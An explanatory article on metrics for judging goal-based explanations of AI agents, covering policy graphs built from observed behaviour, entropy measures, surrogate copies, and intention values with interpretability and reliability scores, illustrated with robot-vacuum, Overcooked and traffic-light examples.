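# Metrics for how interpretable and reliable explanations of AI agents' goals and plans are

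## Explaining an agent by its goals and plans, and what makes an explanation good

Explanations of AI agents often name a goal that the agent pursues and a plan for reaching it. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, have proposed many ways to measure how good such explanations are. Some metrics measure whether people can understand and use an explanation, while others measure whether it is true of the agent. An explanation can score well on one kind of metric and badly on the other.

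An agent, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over time. The vacuum's *state* at any moment includes where it is, how much charge its battery holds and which rooms it has already cleaned. Its *actions* include driving forward, turning and docking with the charger. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. This rule may be partly random, so researchers usually write it as a probability, P(a|s), the chance that the agent takes action a in state s. A *goal* is a situation that the agent acts to bring about, such as a clean floor, and a *plan* is a course of action that should achieve it. Some agents store their goals and plans explicitly. Others, such as a robot that runs on a trained neural network, may go straight from state to action without storing anything that an engineer could identify as a goal.

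Suppose a robot stops cleaning in the middle of the living room and drives off. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to show how hard it is to tell from outside what an agent is doing. The owner could be told "The battery reads 10%", which gives a cause, or "It is going to recharge", which gives a goal. Both may be correct, but from the goal the owner can also work out where the robot will be in two minutes and that it probably isn't broken. In the paper's kitchen example, a chef who is asked why the pot is on the hob will say that dinner is pasta carbonara, which needs cooked pasta, which needs boiling water, and not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. Philosophers call answers of this kind teleological, or telic, because they explain an action by its end.

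People may want to know more about an agent than its goal. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should be able to state the alternatives it considered while planning and why it rejected them, report what it then did, and explain where events departed from the plan. It should do this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. They had in mind a military robot that answers its commander's questions after a mission.

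### How people explain what others do

The preference for goal answers has some basis in psychology. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) sets out a theory in which the way people explain a behaviour depends on whether they see it as intentional. When they see it as unintentional, they cite plain causes, as in "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well in the test". When they see it as intentional, they mostly cite reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which the person decided to act, as in "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well". The "because" clause is the same in both examples, but Anne chose to study for that reason and did not choose to be nervous.

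People can also explain an intentional act by the *causal history* of the agent's reasons, as in "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy." Kim presumably never thought "I am lazy, therefore I should stay at home", but her laziness influenced what she did think. Or they can cite *enabling factors*, which explain how the act succeeded. For the cleaning robot, a causal history might be that the manufacturer programmed it to protect its battery, and an enabling factor might be that somebody had left the hall door open.

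Reasons are the most common kind of explanation. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) puts them at three in four cases, citing Malle's research. That is a fair overall figure, but the share depends on whether people are explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. In the first of the 2007 studies, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain each. They gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories (background factors) for their own intentional acts, and 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories for other people's. The researchers noted that this study had produced unusually many causal histories. In their second study, people favoured reasons in both cases, but far more strongly when explaining themselves (1.27 to 0.23) than when explaining others (0.99 to 0.42).

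Anyone watching a robot is an observer, so the less lopsided figures are probably the relevant ones. In the first study, observers also cited desires about twice as often as beliefs, while people explaining their own behavior did the reverse. Malle and colleagues think this is because beliefs tend to be idiosyncratic, whereas an outsider can often guess a desire from general knowledge of how people behave. If the same holds for machines, it would support methods that start from an observer's guess about the goal.

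The distinction between causal answers and goal answers is less clear than the robot example suggests. If someone says they turned on a sprinkler "because the plants were dry", Malle and colleagues count this as a reason, specifically a belief stated without "I thought". By that standard, "the battery reads 10%" could also be a reason, provided the speaker thinks the robot is acting on the reading. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are stricter, and group answers that only list facts about the current state with the explanations people give for unintentional behaviour. Under either classification, such an answer leaves out the purpose of the action.

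Miller's survey of the social science of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that this carries over from people to machines, because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the framework they use for each other. User studies of self-driving cars, such as *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), support this.

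### Grice's maxims and the two measures

An explanation is also a piece of communication, with a sender and a receiver. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed four maxims that a useful contribution to a conversation should follow, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues apply them to explanations of agents:

- *Manner*: the receiver should find the explanation clear. "It is going to recharge" passes, and a printout of motor voltages does not.
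- *Quality*: the explanation should be true.
- *Quantity*: it should be long enough to inform and no longer.
- *Relation*: it should be relevant. The battery is low because the robot has been running for an hour, because the owner pressed a button, because guests are coming, and at some point on that chain the causes stop being of interest.

Quantity is easier to satisfy in a dialogue than in a single statement. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a position paper from the same research group, gives the example of an agent that explains a move upwards by saying it wanted a sponge. It waits for a second question before adding that it believes the sponges are up there, and for a third before adding that it can see one.

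The group turns the maxim of manner into a measure of *interpretability*, which depends on the receiver, and the maxim of quality into a measure of *reliability*, which depends only on the sender. They treat the two as separate objectives that tend to conflict. The most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, which almost nobody could use. The most interpretable might be a simplified description that misleads. For example, "It goes home when the battery is low" is easy to understand, but if the robot also goes home when its dust bin is full, an owner who relies on that explanation will eventually replace a working battery.

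The conflict comes from complexity, so a simple enough agent avoids it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, reserve the word "transparent" for explanations that the user can readily understand and that also match how the system really decides. A small decision tree can meet both conditions because a person can read all of it and it is the decision procedure, whereas a deep neural network cannot and needs a separate tool to explain it. They also point out that users' understanding is hard to measure because people with different expertise can understand the same material differently.

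The policy-graph work, which builds a simplified map of an agent's behaviour from observation, defines interpretability and reliability more narrowly. Interpretability is the share of the time for which some goal is available as an explanation, and reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils a goal once an observer has attributed it. The interpretability score therefore measures coverage, not whether a listener understands the explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that they can skip testing understanding because the person who wants the explanation proposes the candidate goals and so should understand them. This argument is reasonable when the same person proposes the goals and reads the explanation, but weaker when an engineer writes the goals and a customer reads the explanation.

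### Faithful, plausible, reliable

"True of the agent" can mean more than one thing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language-processing models, but its distinction between faithful and plausible explanations also applies to agents. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, developers can train a separate component on explanations that humans wrote, and it will learn to produce convincing text whether or not that text reflects how the model decided. Language models' accounts of their own behaviour may have the same problem.

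Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

An explanation can help people do their jobs even if it misrepresents how the system reached its decision, so testing whether it helps does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they perform better with the system than without it, even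 though every highlight is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model well enough not to need one.

Another kind of test measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, called forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's decision without access to the model. Langley and colleagues proposed a similar test for agents, in which people talk with the agent and then predict its behaviour in future situations. This is more objective than asking people whether they liked the explanation, but a good score doesn't always mean that the explanation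 helped. Most people could predict without any explanation that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery will head for its charger. A bad score could mean that the explanation was false or only that it was confusing.

Reliability, in the policy-graph sense, measures only how often the attributed goal is fulfilled, without using a human predictor. An agent can pass this test without representing the goal internally. Imagine two cleaning robots. One has a map with the charger marked on it and computes a route there when its battery runs low. The other has a single rule: turn towards the strongest infrared signal whenever the charge drops below 15%. The charger happens to emit infrared. An owner who says "it is going to recharge" might be right 46 times out of 50 with either robot, a reliability of 92%, but the sentence describes the internal workings of the robot with the map much better. If somebody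 put an electric heater in the kitchen, the infrared robot might drive up to it and sit there until its battery died.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that the intentions they attribute to agents may not exist. The position paper *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* even says that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they lack consciousness. The group defends the practice on pragmatic grounds. People constantly attribute intentions to each other and to machines based on a few anecdotes, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a viable if dangerous strategy. It would be better to state the attribution precisely, check it against many observations and report how often it held, and an auditor who cannot see inside the agent may have no other option.

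How much this leaves out depends on whether two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many existing tests of faithfulness. If the assumption holds, a perfect match in behaviour proves faithfulness. The example of the two robots suggests that it could hold only if the predictions match in every situation, including those with heaters, and no set of observations covers every situation. A high reliability score is therefore good evidence about the conditions the data came from and weaker evidence about any others.

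Faithfulness may never be complete either. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers kept finding such inputs and declaring methods unfaithful. They thought this was unproductive, since every method would eventually fail, and argued for judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, or for some regions of the input space, or even for single decisions. In the robot's case, "it is going to recharge" could explain its behavior very well below 15% charge but poorly when the bin is full. The explanation can still be very useful to someone who knows when it is reliable.

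### What people use explanations for

How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list four uses. Whoever is responsible for the agent can *justify* its behaviour to others and answer for it. The person receiving the explanation can *control* the agent by finding and correcting its flaws. Developers can *improve* the agent when users report behaviour that makes no sense. People can also *learn* from an agent that has worked out something they don't know.

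These uses need different things from a metric. A warehouse worker who wants to keep out of a robot's way needs to know where it will go next, so a goal that reliably predicts this is enough, however the robot works inside. An engineer who has to stop the infrared robot from parking next to heaters needs to know about the rule. The explanation "it wants to recharge" would send the engineer looking for a fault in a map the robot doesn't have.

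Justification is the use of explanations most open to abuse. Rosenfeld and Richardson define it as giving the user grounds to accept a decision, and they note that this requires no connection to the logic that produced the decision. A company that measured only whether customers accepted its explanations could score highly with made-up ones.

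## Building a model of the agent from its observed behaviour

To check how often an explanation such as "it is going to recharge" is right, an observer needs a record of the robot's behaviour and a way to summarise it. One such summary is a *policy graph*, whose nodes are simplified states, such as "in the hall with a low battery". Its arrows are the actions that moved the agent between them, each with its observed probability. The graph therefore describes both what the agent does and how its surroundings respond.

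Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built an early system of this kind that let robots describe their policies to the people working beside them. A person could ask when the robot takes a certain action, what it will do under certain conditions, or why it didn't do something else. One answer was that the robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. The system worked for robots with hand-written rules and those trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

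### From a log to a graph

The observer watches the agent and records the state, the action and the next state at every step. A function called the *discretiser* then reduces each raw state to a short list of readable facts, or *predicates*. For a robot vacuum, exact coordinates and a battery voltage might become "in the hall" and "battery low". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend keeping the raw log as well, because answering later questions may require a different discretiser.

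The rest is counting. Let N be the number of recorded steps, N(s) the number that began in state s, N(s,a) the number of those in which the agent took action a, and N(s,a,s') the number of those that ended in state s'. Then:

P(s) = N(s) / N

P(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

P(s'|a,s) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

Suppose that 200 steps in a log of 10,000 begin with the vacuum in the hall with a low battery. In 180 of them it drives towards the charger, and in 171 of those 180 it ends up beside the charger. P(s), the share of time the vacuum spends in this state, is then 200/10,000 = 0.02. P(a|s), which describes its policy, is 180/200 = 0.90, and P(s'|a,s), which describes how the environment responds to the action, is 171/180 = 0.95.

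This method doesn't require the agent's code, neural network or reward, and anyone who doubts a probability can check the events it was calculated from. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that builds graphs from fewer than 500 steps. However, it also uses the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

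Counting rests on two assumptions. One is the *Markov property*, which holds if, given the current state, earlier states make no difference to what comes next. The observer can then multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of a whole course of action. A poor discretiser can break this property. For example, a robot vacuum might clean the kitchen and the living room in turn, passing through the hall each time. If the state records only "in the hall", the graph will show a 50% chance of turning either way, although the last room cleaned always determines the next. Adding the last room cleaned to the state would fix this.

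The other assumption is that the agent has visited each state often enough. If it has visited a state twice, the estimated probability of any action there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If it has never tried an action in some state, the graph contains nothing about what that action would lead to.

### Discretisers, and a cooking game to test them on

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want a discretiser to produce few enough states that most new observations fall into states already seen. This conflicts with their demand that states be detailed enough to express the agent's possible goals and to let a person recognise the situation. They also want a measure of distance between states, so that a similar state can replace a missing one. Anyone can propose a discretiser, though an expert will probably need fewer attempts to find a good one.

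Software can also choose the boundaries between categories. Liu and colleagues group raw states with a clustering algorithm, then label the groups with predicates that users supplied. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) fits a small decision tree to each measurement to find the thresholds that best separate the agent's actions. In all four test environments, rules with these thresholds matched the agent's actions more often than rules that split each measurement at its median, by 1.6 to 15.2 percentage points. But a fitted threshold may not mean much to a person. If a telecoms engineer calls a signal-quality reading high above 13 decibels and the fitted threshold is 10, the word "high" in the explanation would mislead the engineer.

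The policy-graph researchers chose their predicates by hand and tested them on Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. A cook can move in four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, scoop the soup into a dish and carry it to a service tile. Both cooks receive the same reward, whoever does the work. The group's papers describe this reward differently. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) lists 20 points for a delivery and 3 to 5 for some earlier steps, whereas Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) write that only deliveries score.

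The five kitchen layouts call for different amounts of teamwork. "Simple" is a cramped room with one pot, where the cooks get in each other's way. "Random 1" and "Random 3" have narrow corridors where the cooks can block each other. "Unident_s" splits the kitchen in two and gives each cook everything it needs. "Random 0" also splits the kitchen, but puts the onions and dishes on the left and the pots and service tile on the right, so the left cook has to pass things over the counter.

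The researchers compared three pairs of cooks:

- Two agents that learned together from scratch with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They averaged a reward of 387.87 in Simple and 395.01 in Random 0.
- An agent that imitates recorded human players, and a *human-collaborating agent* that learned to work with it. They averaged 251.26 and 107.99.
- An agent that acts at random, with one of the PPO agents as its partner. They averaged 21.55 and 7.61.

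The researchers stopped training before the agents had settled on an optimal policy, so even the better ones sometimes behave erratically. This makes them a fairer test than perfect players would be.

Four discretisers describe these kitchens. The basic one, D1, records what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and the next move that would bring the agent closer to each useful item. D2 adds what the partner is holding, D3 adds the partner's compass direction, and D4 adds both. The number of possible states grows quickly with these additions. Domènech i Vila and colleagues calculate that their ten predicates, which are much like D4's, have 37,324,800 combinations. They observed 1,500 games of at most 400 steps for each graph, so they saw less than 2% of the combinations even if no state recurred. Many of the unseen combinations are presumably impossible, but some will turn up later.

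### Uncertainty about the next step

Before anyone names a goal, the observer can ask how well the graph predicts what happens next. The usual measure is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, a fair coin toss has one bit, and an even choice among six actions has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. For a state s, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the total entropy over the next action and the next state together:

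H(s) = −Σ P(s',a|s) log₂ P(s',a|s), summed over all a and s'

They divide it into *action entropy*, the uncertainty about what the agent will do, and *world entropy*, the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the action is fixed:

H_a(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

H_w(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|a,s) log₂ P(s'|a,s)

H_a(s) and H_w(s) add up to the total because P(s',a|s) equals P(a|s) × P(s'|a,s), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This splits the total into two parts. In the part with log₂ P(a|s), the probabilities P(s'|a,s) add up to 1, which leaves H_a(s). The other part is H_w(s).

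In one state from the graphs of Domènech i Vila and colleagues, a cook stands at the onion supply holding a dish. It moves right 80% of the time and otherwise tries to interact with the onions, which does nothing because its hands are full. The action entropy is 0.72 bits. The world entropy would be zero if each action always led to the same next state. If the partner were instead equally likely to be in either of two places after the cook moves right, there would be one bit of uncertainty 80% of the time, so the world entropy would be 0.8 bits and the total 1.52. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score a whole graph by averaging over its states, weighting each by its probability, P(s).

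More detailed discretisers tend to lower action entropy and raise world entropy. For the human-collaborating agent in Simple, going from D1 to D4 reduces action entropy from 1.46 to 1.31 bits and raises world entropy from 0.52 to 0.90 bits. Information about the partner makes the agent's next action slightly easier to predict, but the next state now includes the partner's position and cargo, which are hard to predict. Total entropy rises from 1.98 to 2.21 bits, so D1, the least detailed description, scores best on that measure.

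The random agent is a useful check. Its action entropy in Simple stays between 2.54 and 2.57 bits under all four discretisers, as it should for an agent that ignores its surroundings. (The papers give the probability of each of its actions as 20%, which cannot be right for six actions, but the measured entropy fits one in six.)

A poor discretiser can also produce low entropy. If it put everything into a single state, the world entropy would be zero because the next state would always be the same. If it added the date and time to every state, each state would occur once, with one action and one successor. Both entropies would then be zero, but the graph would only copy the log. The same bias affects any graph with many rarely visited states, so a drop in entropy from D1 to D4 may partly reflect fewer observations per state. Liu and colleagues guard against this by penalising every extra node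 when they choose how finely to divide the states.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues also build "greedy" graphs that keep only the most common action in each state. For a cook holding soup at the service tile, the full graph gives a 94.05% chance of interacting and the greedy graph gives 100%. Because a greedy graph has only one action per state, its action entropy is always zero, even if it describes the agent poorly.

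### Letting a copy act from the graph

A more practical test is to use the graph to play the game. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) does this with a *surrogate*, a copy of the agent that chooses each action by looking up its current state in the graph. The paper uses CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps.

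Climent and colleagues began with the ten predicates that Hayes and Shah used, which describe, for example, whether the pole is falling left or the cart is moving right. Hayes and Shah had validated their explanations by comparing them with sentences that human experts wrote. But when Climent and colleagues let a copy of the agent act on these predicates, it often dropped the pole. They suspected that the trained agent recognised a situation the predicates could not express, in which the pole leans to one side but stays stable because the cart is moving. After they added two predicates for this situation, the copy succeeded in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the original agent. They concluded that human judgement of the explanations may not be enough, which agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility.

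In the Overcooked work, the copy draws its actions at random from P(a|s). If it meets a state that is not in the graph, it uses one that differs in a single predicate, and if there is none, it picks any action at random. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score the graph by the difference in expected reward over a game of T steps:

ΔR(T) = E[total reward of the agent] − E[total reward of the copy]

By this formula a positive gap means that the copy did worse. The results they print have the opposite sign. For the human-collaborating agent in Random 0, two of the gaps are −107.99, and the original pair's average reward was exactly 107.99. The copy must have scored zero, since the formula as written would have it earning precisely double. With the signs read this way, the results for the human-collaborating agent are:

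| Layout (agent's reward) | Discretiser | Action entropy | World entropy | Total entropy | Copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (251.26) | D1 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 1.98 | 190.30 |
| | D2 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 2.15 | 216.60 |
| | D3 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 226.00 |
| | D4 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 2.21 | 243.90 |
| Random 0 (107.99) | D1 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 2.17 | 0 |
| | D2 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 2.25 | 0 |
| | D3 | 1.65 | 0.79 | 2.44 | 108.60 |
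| | D4 | 1.49 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 116.60 |

In Simple, more detailed graphs do better on both action entropy and reward. In Random 0, the two measures conflict. D2 has lower action entropy than D3, but its copy never scores, while D3's copy does as well as the original. Total entropy is an even worse guide, since it is best for the two graphs whose copies fail completely. These copies seem to fail because their graphs leave out where the partner is standing, which matters in a kitchen where one cook depends on the other to pass the onions.

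The reward gap also has problems. A copy that beats the original, as D4's does in Random 0, has probably captured a somewhat different policy. Equal rewards don't guarantee equal behaviour either. In CartPole, the agent and its copy succeeded almost equally often, but Domènech i Vila and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.26 between the agent's average cart movements and the copy's. In Simple, the random agent's copies come within about one point of its reward because a random copy of a random agent scores just as badly, so the small gap doesn't show whether there was any behaviour to explain. In Unident_s, the human-collaborating agent never learned its job and its partner does all the cooking, so a copy can collect most of the reward without contributing.

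Comparing actions directly avoids some of this. Liu and colleagues measure *fidelity*, the share of steps at which the agent does what the graph predicts. But higher fidelity does not always bring higher reward. Terra and colleagues turned explanations of an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas into rules that could act in its place. The most faithful rules matched 80.2% of the agent's actions and earned a reward of 10.10 per episode. A cruder set matched only 70.4% but earned 10.88, closer to the agent's own 11.08. Presumably many of the cruder set's mistakes came when the choice of tilt hardly mattered.

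Using the reward gap also makes the method less independent. An observer can build the graph without knowing the reward, but computing the gap requires the reward and an environment in which to run the copy. An auditor who has only a log can therefore compute entropy but not the reward gap.

### The traffic light

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented example to show how entropy can mislead. An agent faces a traffic light that is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. It can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red incurs a penalty, and no other move is rewarded or penalised. The agent behaves perfectly. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, down or right with equal probability.

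Consider two discretisers, each able to tell only one colour from the rest. One separates green from "red or yellow". A copy acting from its graph always goes up on green and never on red, so it earns as much as the agent. The other separates red from "yellow or green". In that merged state the agent went left 90% of the time and up 10%, so the copy does the same and misses nine out of ten rewards. (The paper goes further and says that this discretiser cannot represent an optimal policy. It can, since going up on yellow costs nothing and a policy of going up whenever the light isn't red would be optimal, but that isn't the policy a graph of this agent contains.)

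Action entropy wrongly gives the better score to the graph with the useless copy. With green separate, the agent spends 95% of its time in the merged state, where it goes left 64.9% of the time and down or right 17.5% each, an entropy of 1.29 bits. Green contributes no entropy, so the expected action entropy is 0.95 × 1.29, or 1.22 bits. With red separate, the agent spends half its time in red at 1.58 bits and half in the merged state at 0.47 bits, which gives 1.03 bits.

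The paper gives these two figures as 0.89 and 0.71. Both are in nats (natural logarithm), although the paper's formula uses bits, and the first also omits the factor of 0.95. Correcting both errors changes the numbers but not the ranking.

The weighting by P(s) is part of the problem because it makes a state that comes up 5% of the time nearly irrelevant, even if all the reward depends on it. Liu and colleagues use a plain average over states instead, which would rank the two graphs correctly here, with 0.64 bits for the graph that separates green and 1.03 for the other. But in a large graph, a plain average counts a state the agent visited once as much as one it visited ten thousand times.

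The observer also cannot simply pick out the important states by their entropy. Liu and colleagues mark a state as *critical* when the agent's policy there is among the least random, reasoning that an agent sticks to one action where the choice matters. This works for green but fails for red, where the agent must avoid one action and can choose freely among the other three, so entropy is highest there.

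Entropy measures how predictable the agent is. An agent can be unpredictable because the observer has overlooked something or because it has several equally good options. At the red light, the agent's choice between left and right needs no explanation, but its refusal to go up does. P(s), P(a|s) and P(s'|a,s) are not enough to distinguish these cases without a hypothesis about what the agent is trying to achieve, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add hypothesised goals to the graph.

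## Measuring how often a goal explains the behaviour and how often it comes true

An observer adds goals to a policy graph by guessing what the agent is trying to do, then calculating how likely the agent is to do it from each state in the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the guessed goal a *desire* and the probability an *intention value*. They use the intention values to calculate how often a goal is available as an explanation and how often that goal comes true.

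### Desires and intention values

A desire d consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that fulfils the desire when the agent takes it in one of those states. For a robot vacuum's desire to recharge, S_d could contain every state in which the battery is low and the charger is within reach, and a_d would be docking. A desire is only the observer's hypothesis and may be wrong. When a desire shows up in an agent's behaviour, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the cause to be an explicit rule, the reward function or a bias in the training data.

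This definition suits goals of doing something at the right moment. It doesn't directly cover goals of keeping something true, such as holding the pole upright in CartPole, though the group is optimistic about extending it. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) allows a desire to have several actions, so a car can let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping.

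Two simple sums give a first check on a desire:

P(s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(s), summed over the states in S_d

P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d|s) P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d), summed over the same states

The first sum is how often the agent has the chance to fulfil the desire, and the second is how often it takes that chance. If the vacuum is at the charger with a low battery for 20% of its steps and docks on 90% of those occasions, the sums are 0.20 and 0.90. If it never docked, the observer could drop the hypothesis at once. These sums cover only the moments when the charger is within reach, but the owner probably wants an explanation earlier, when the robot leaves the living room.

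The intention value extends the calculation to all the other states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues follow Cohen and Levesque, who held that an agent intends something if it can bring it about and is committed to doing so. The graph already covers both parts, the first in P(s'|a,s) and the second in P(a|s). The intention value adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in fulfilment:

P(path) = product of P(a|s) × P(s'|a,s) over every step of the path

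I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path), summed over all paths from s to a state in S_d

The sum leaves out any path that fulfils the desire before its final step. Otherwise, a robot that docks, cleans again and docks a second time would count twice, and the sum would be the expected number of dockings, which can be greater than 1.

### Working backwards from the charger

Suppose an observer logs 50 runs of a robot vacuum, 100 steps in all. Every run begins with one step of cleaning. In 25 runs, the owner then switches the robot off and the run ends. In the other 25, the battery runs low while the robot is away from its charger. The robot reaches the charger in 20 of these runs and gets stuck under the sofa in 5. Of the 20, 18 end with the robot docking and 2 end without it docking.

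If the robot could go round in circles, there would be infinitely many paths to add up. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore start at the goal and work backwards:

1. Set the intention value of every state to zero.
2. For each state in S_d, add P(a_d|s), the chance that the agent fulfils the desire there and then.
3. Pass each addition back to every state that can lead there, multiplied by the probability of that transition. If the earlier state is itself in S_d, leave out transitions that use a_d, since those would already have fulfilled the desire.
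4. Keep passing additions back until they fall below a cutoff, ε.

In the robot's case, the state at the charger gets 0.9. The low-battery state leads there with probability 0.8, so it gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The cleaning state leads to the low-battery state half the time, so it gets 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The stuck state leads to no other state, so it stays at zero.

The cutoff matters when the graph has loops. If the robot always backed up and tried again after a failed docking, its true chance of docking from the charger would be 1. The algorithm would add 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, then stop at 0.9999 because the next addition, 0.00009, is below the cutoff of 0.0001 that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues usually use. The error is tiny here but can be very large in other graphs.

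### The commitment threshold and the two scores

An intention value of 0.05 is a poor reason to tell anyone that the robot is going to recharge. The observer therefore chooses a *commitment threshold*, C, between 0 and 1, and attributes the intention only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe C as a measure of the observer's scepticism. The two scores depend on it:

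Interpretability = Σ P(s), summed over the states where I_d(s) ≥ C

Reliability = Σ P(s) × I_d(s) / Σ P(s), both summed over those states

The group also calls the first score the *attributed intention probability* and the second the *expected intention*.

| State | Share of steps | Intention value | Attributed at C = 0.3 | At C = 0.5 | At C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.50 | 0.36 | yes | no | no |
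| Low battery, away from charger | 0.25 | 0.72 | yes | yes | no |
| Low battery, at charger | 0.20 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stuck | 0.05 | 0 | no | no | no |
| **Interpretability** | | | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| **Reliability** | | | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At C = 0.5, the observer attributes the intention in the two low-battery states. Interpretability is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, and reliability is (0.25 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.90) / 0.45 = 0.80. Lowering C to 0.3 adds cleaning, which raises interpretability to 0.95 but cuts reliability to 0.54 / 0.95 ≈ 0.57. At C = 0.8, only the state at the charger is left, so interpretability is 0.20 and reliability is 0.90, the same as the two simple sums.

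Because reliability averages over steps, an intention that lasts for several steps counts several times. Suppose the vacuum announces "I am going to recharge" as soon as its intention value passes 0.5. It would make 25 announcements in the 50 runs, one each time the battery ran low, and 18 of them (72%) would come true. The reliability score is higher, at 80%, because the successful runs contain an extra step at the charger, where the prediction is easier. The gap is wider at C = 0.3, where the robot would make its announcement at the start of all 50 runs and be right in 36% of them, compared with a score of 57%.

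For an overall score, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues combine all the desires into one called *Any*. Its intention value in each state is the highest value of any single desire:

I_Any(s) = max over d of I_d(s)

This can understate how much the observer knows. If the house had two chargers and the robot were equally likely to use either, the desire to use each one might have an intention value of 0.45. The owner could be 90% sure that the robot was about to recharge, yet at C = 0.5 there would be no intention to report. Defining a single desire that covers both chargers would solve the problem.

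The researchers write that adding more desires raises interpretability without affecting reliability. That is true of each desire's own reliability, but the reliability of Any can fall. For example, the observer could add a desire to vacuum under the bed, with an intention value of 0.55 during cleaning and zero elsewhere. At C = 0.5, this would raise the interpretability of Any from 0.45 to 0.95 but lower its reliability from 0.80 to 0.67.

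### The trade-off curve

Raising C removes the states with the lowest intention values, so reliability cannot fall and interpretability cannot rise. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the two scores against each other as C changes and compare the result to a ROC curve, which shows how a test's correct detections trade off against its false alarms. Someone who only wants a rough idea of what the vacuum is trying to do might choose C = 0.3, while someone who has to keep a toddler out of its way might prefer 0.8.

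The robot's curve has only three points because the robot has only three different intention values above zero. For instance, any C up to 0.36 gives the same scores as 0.3. When C is above 0.9, the observer never attributes the intention, so interpretability is zero and reliability is undefined.

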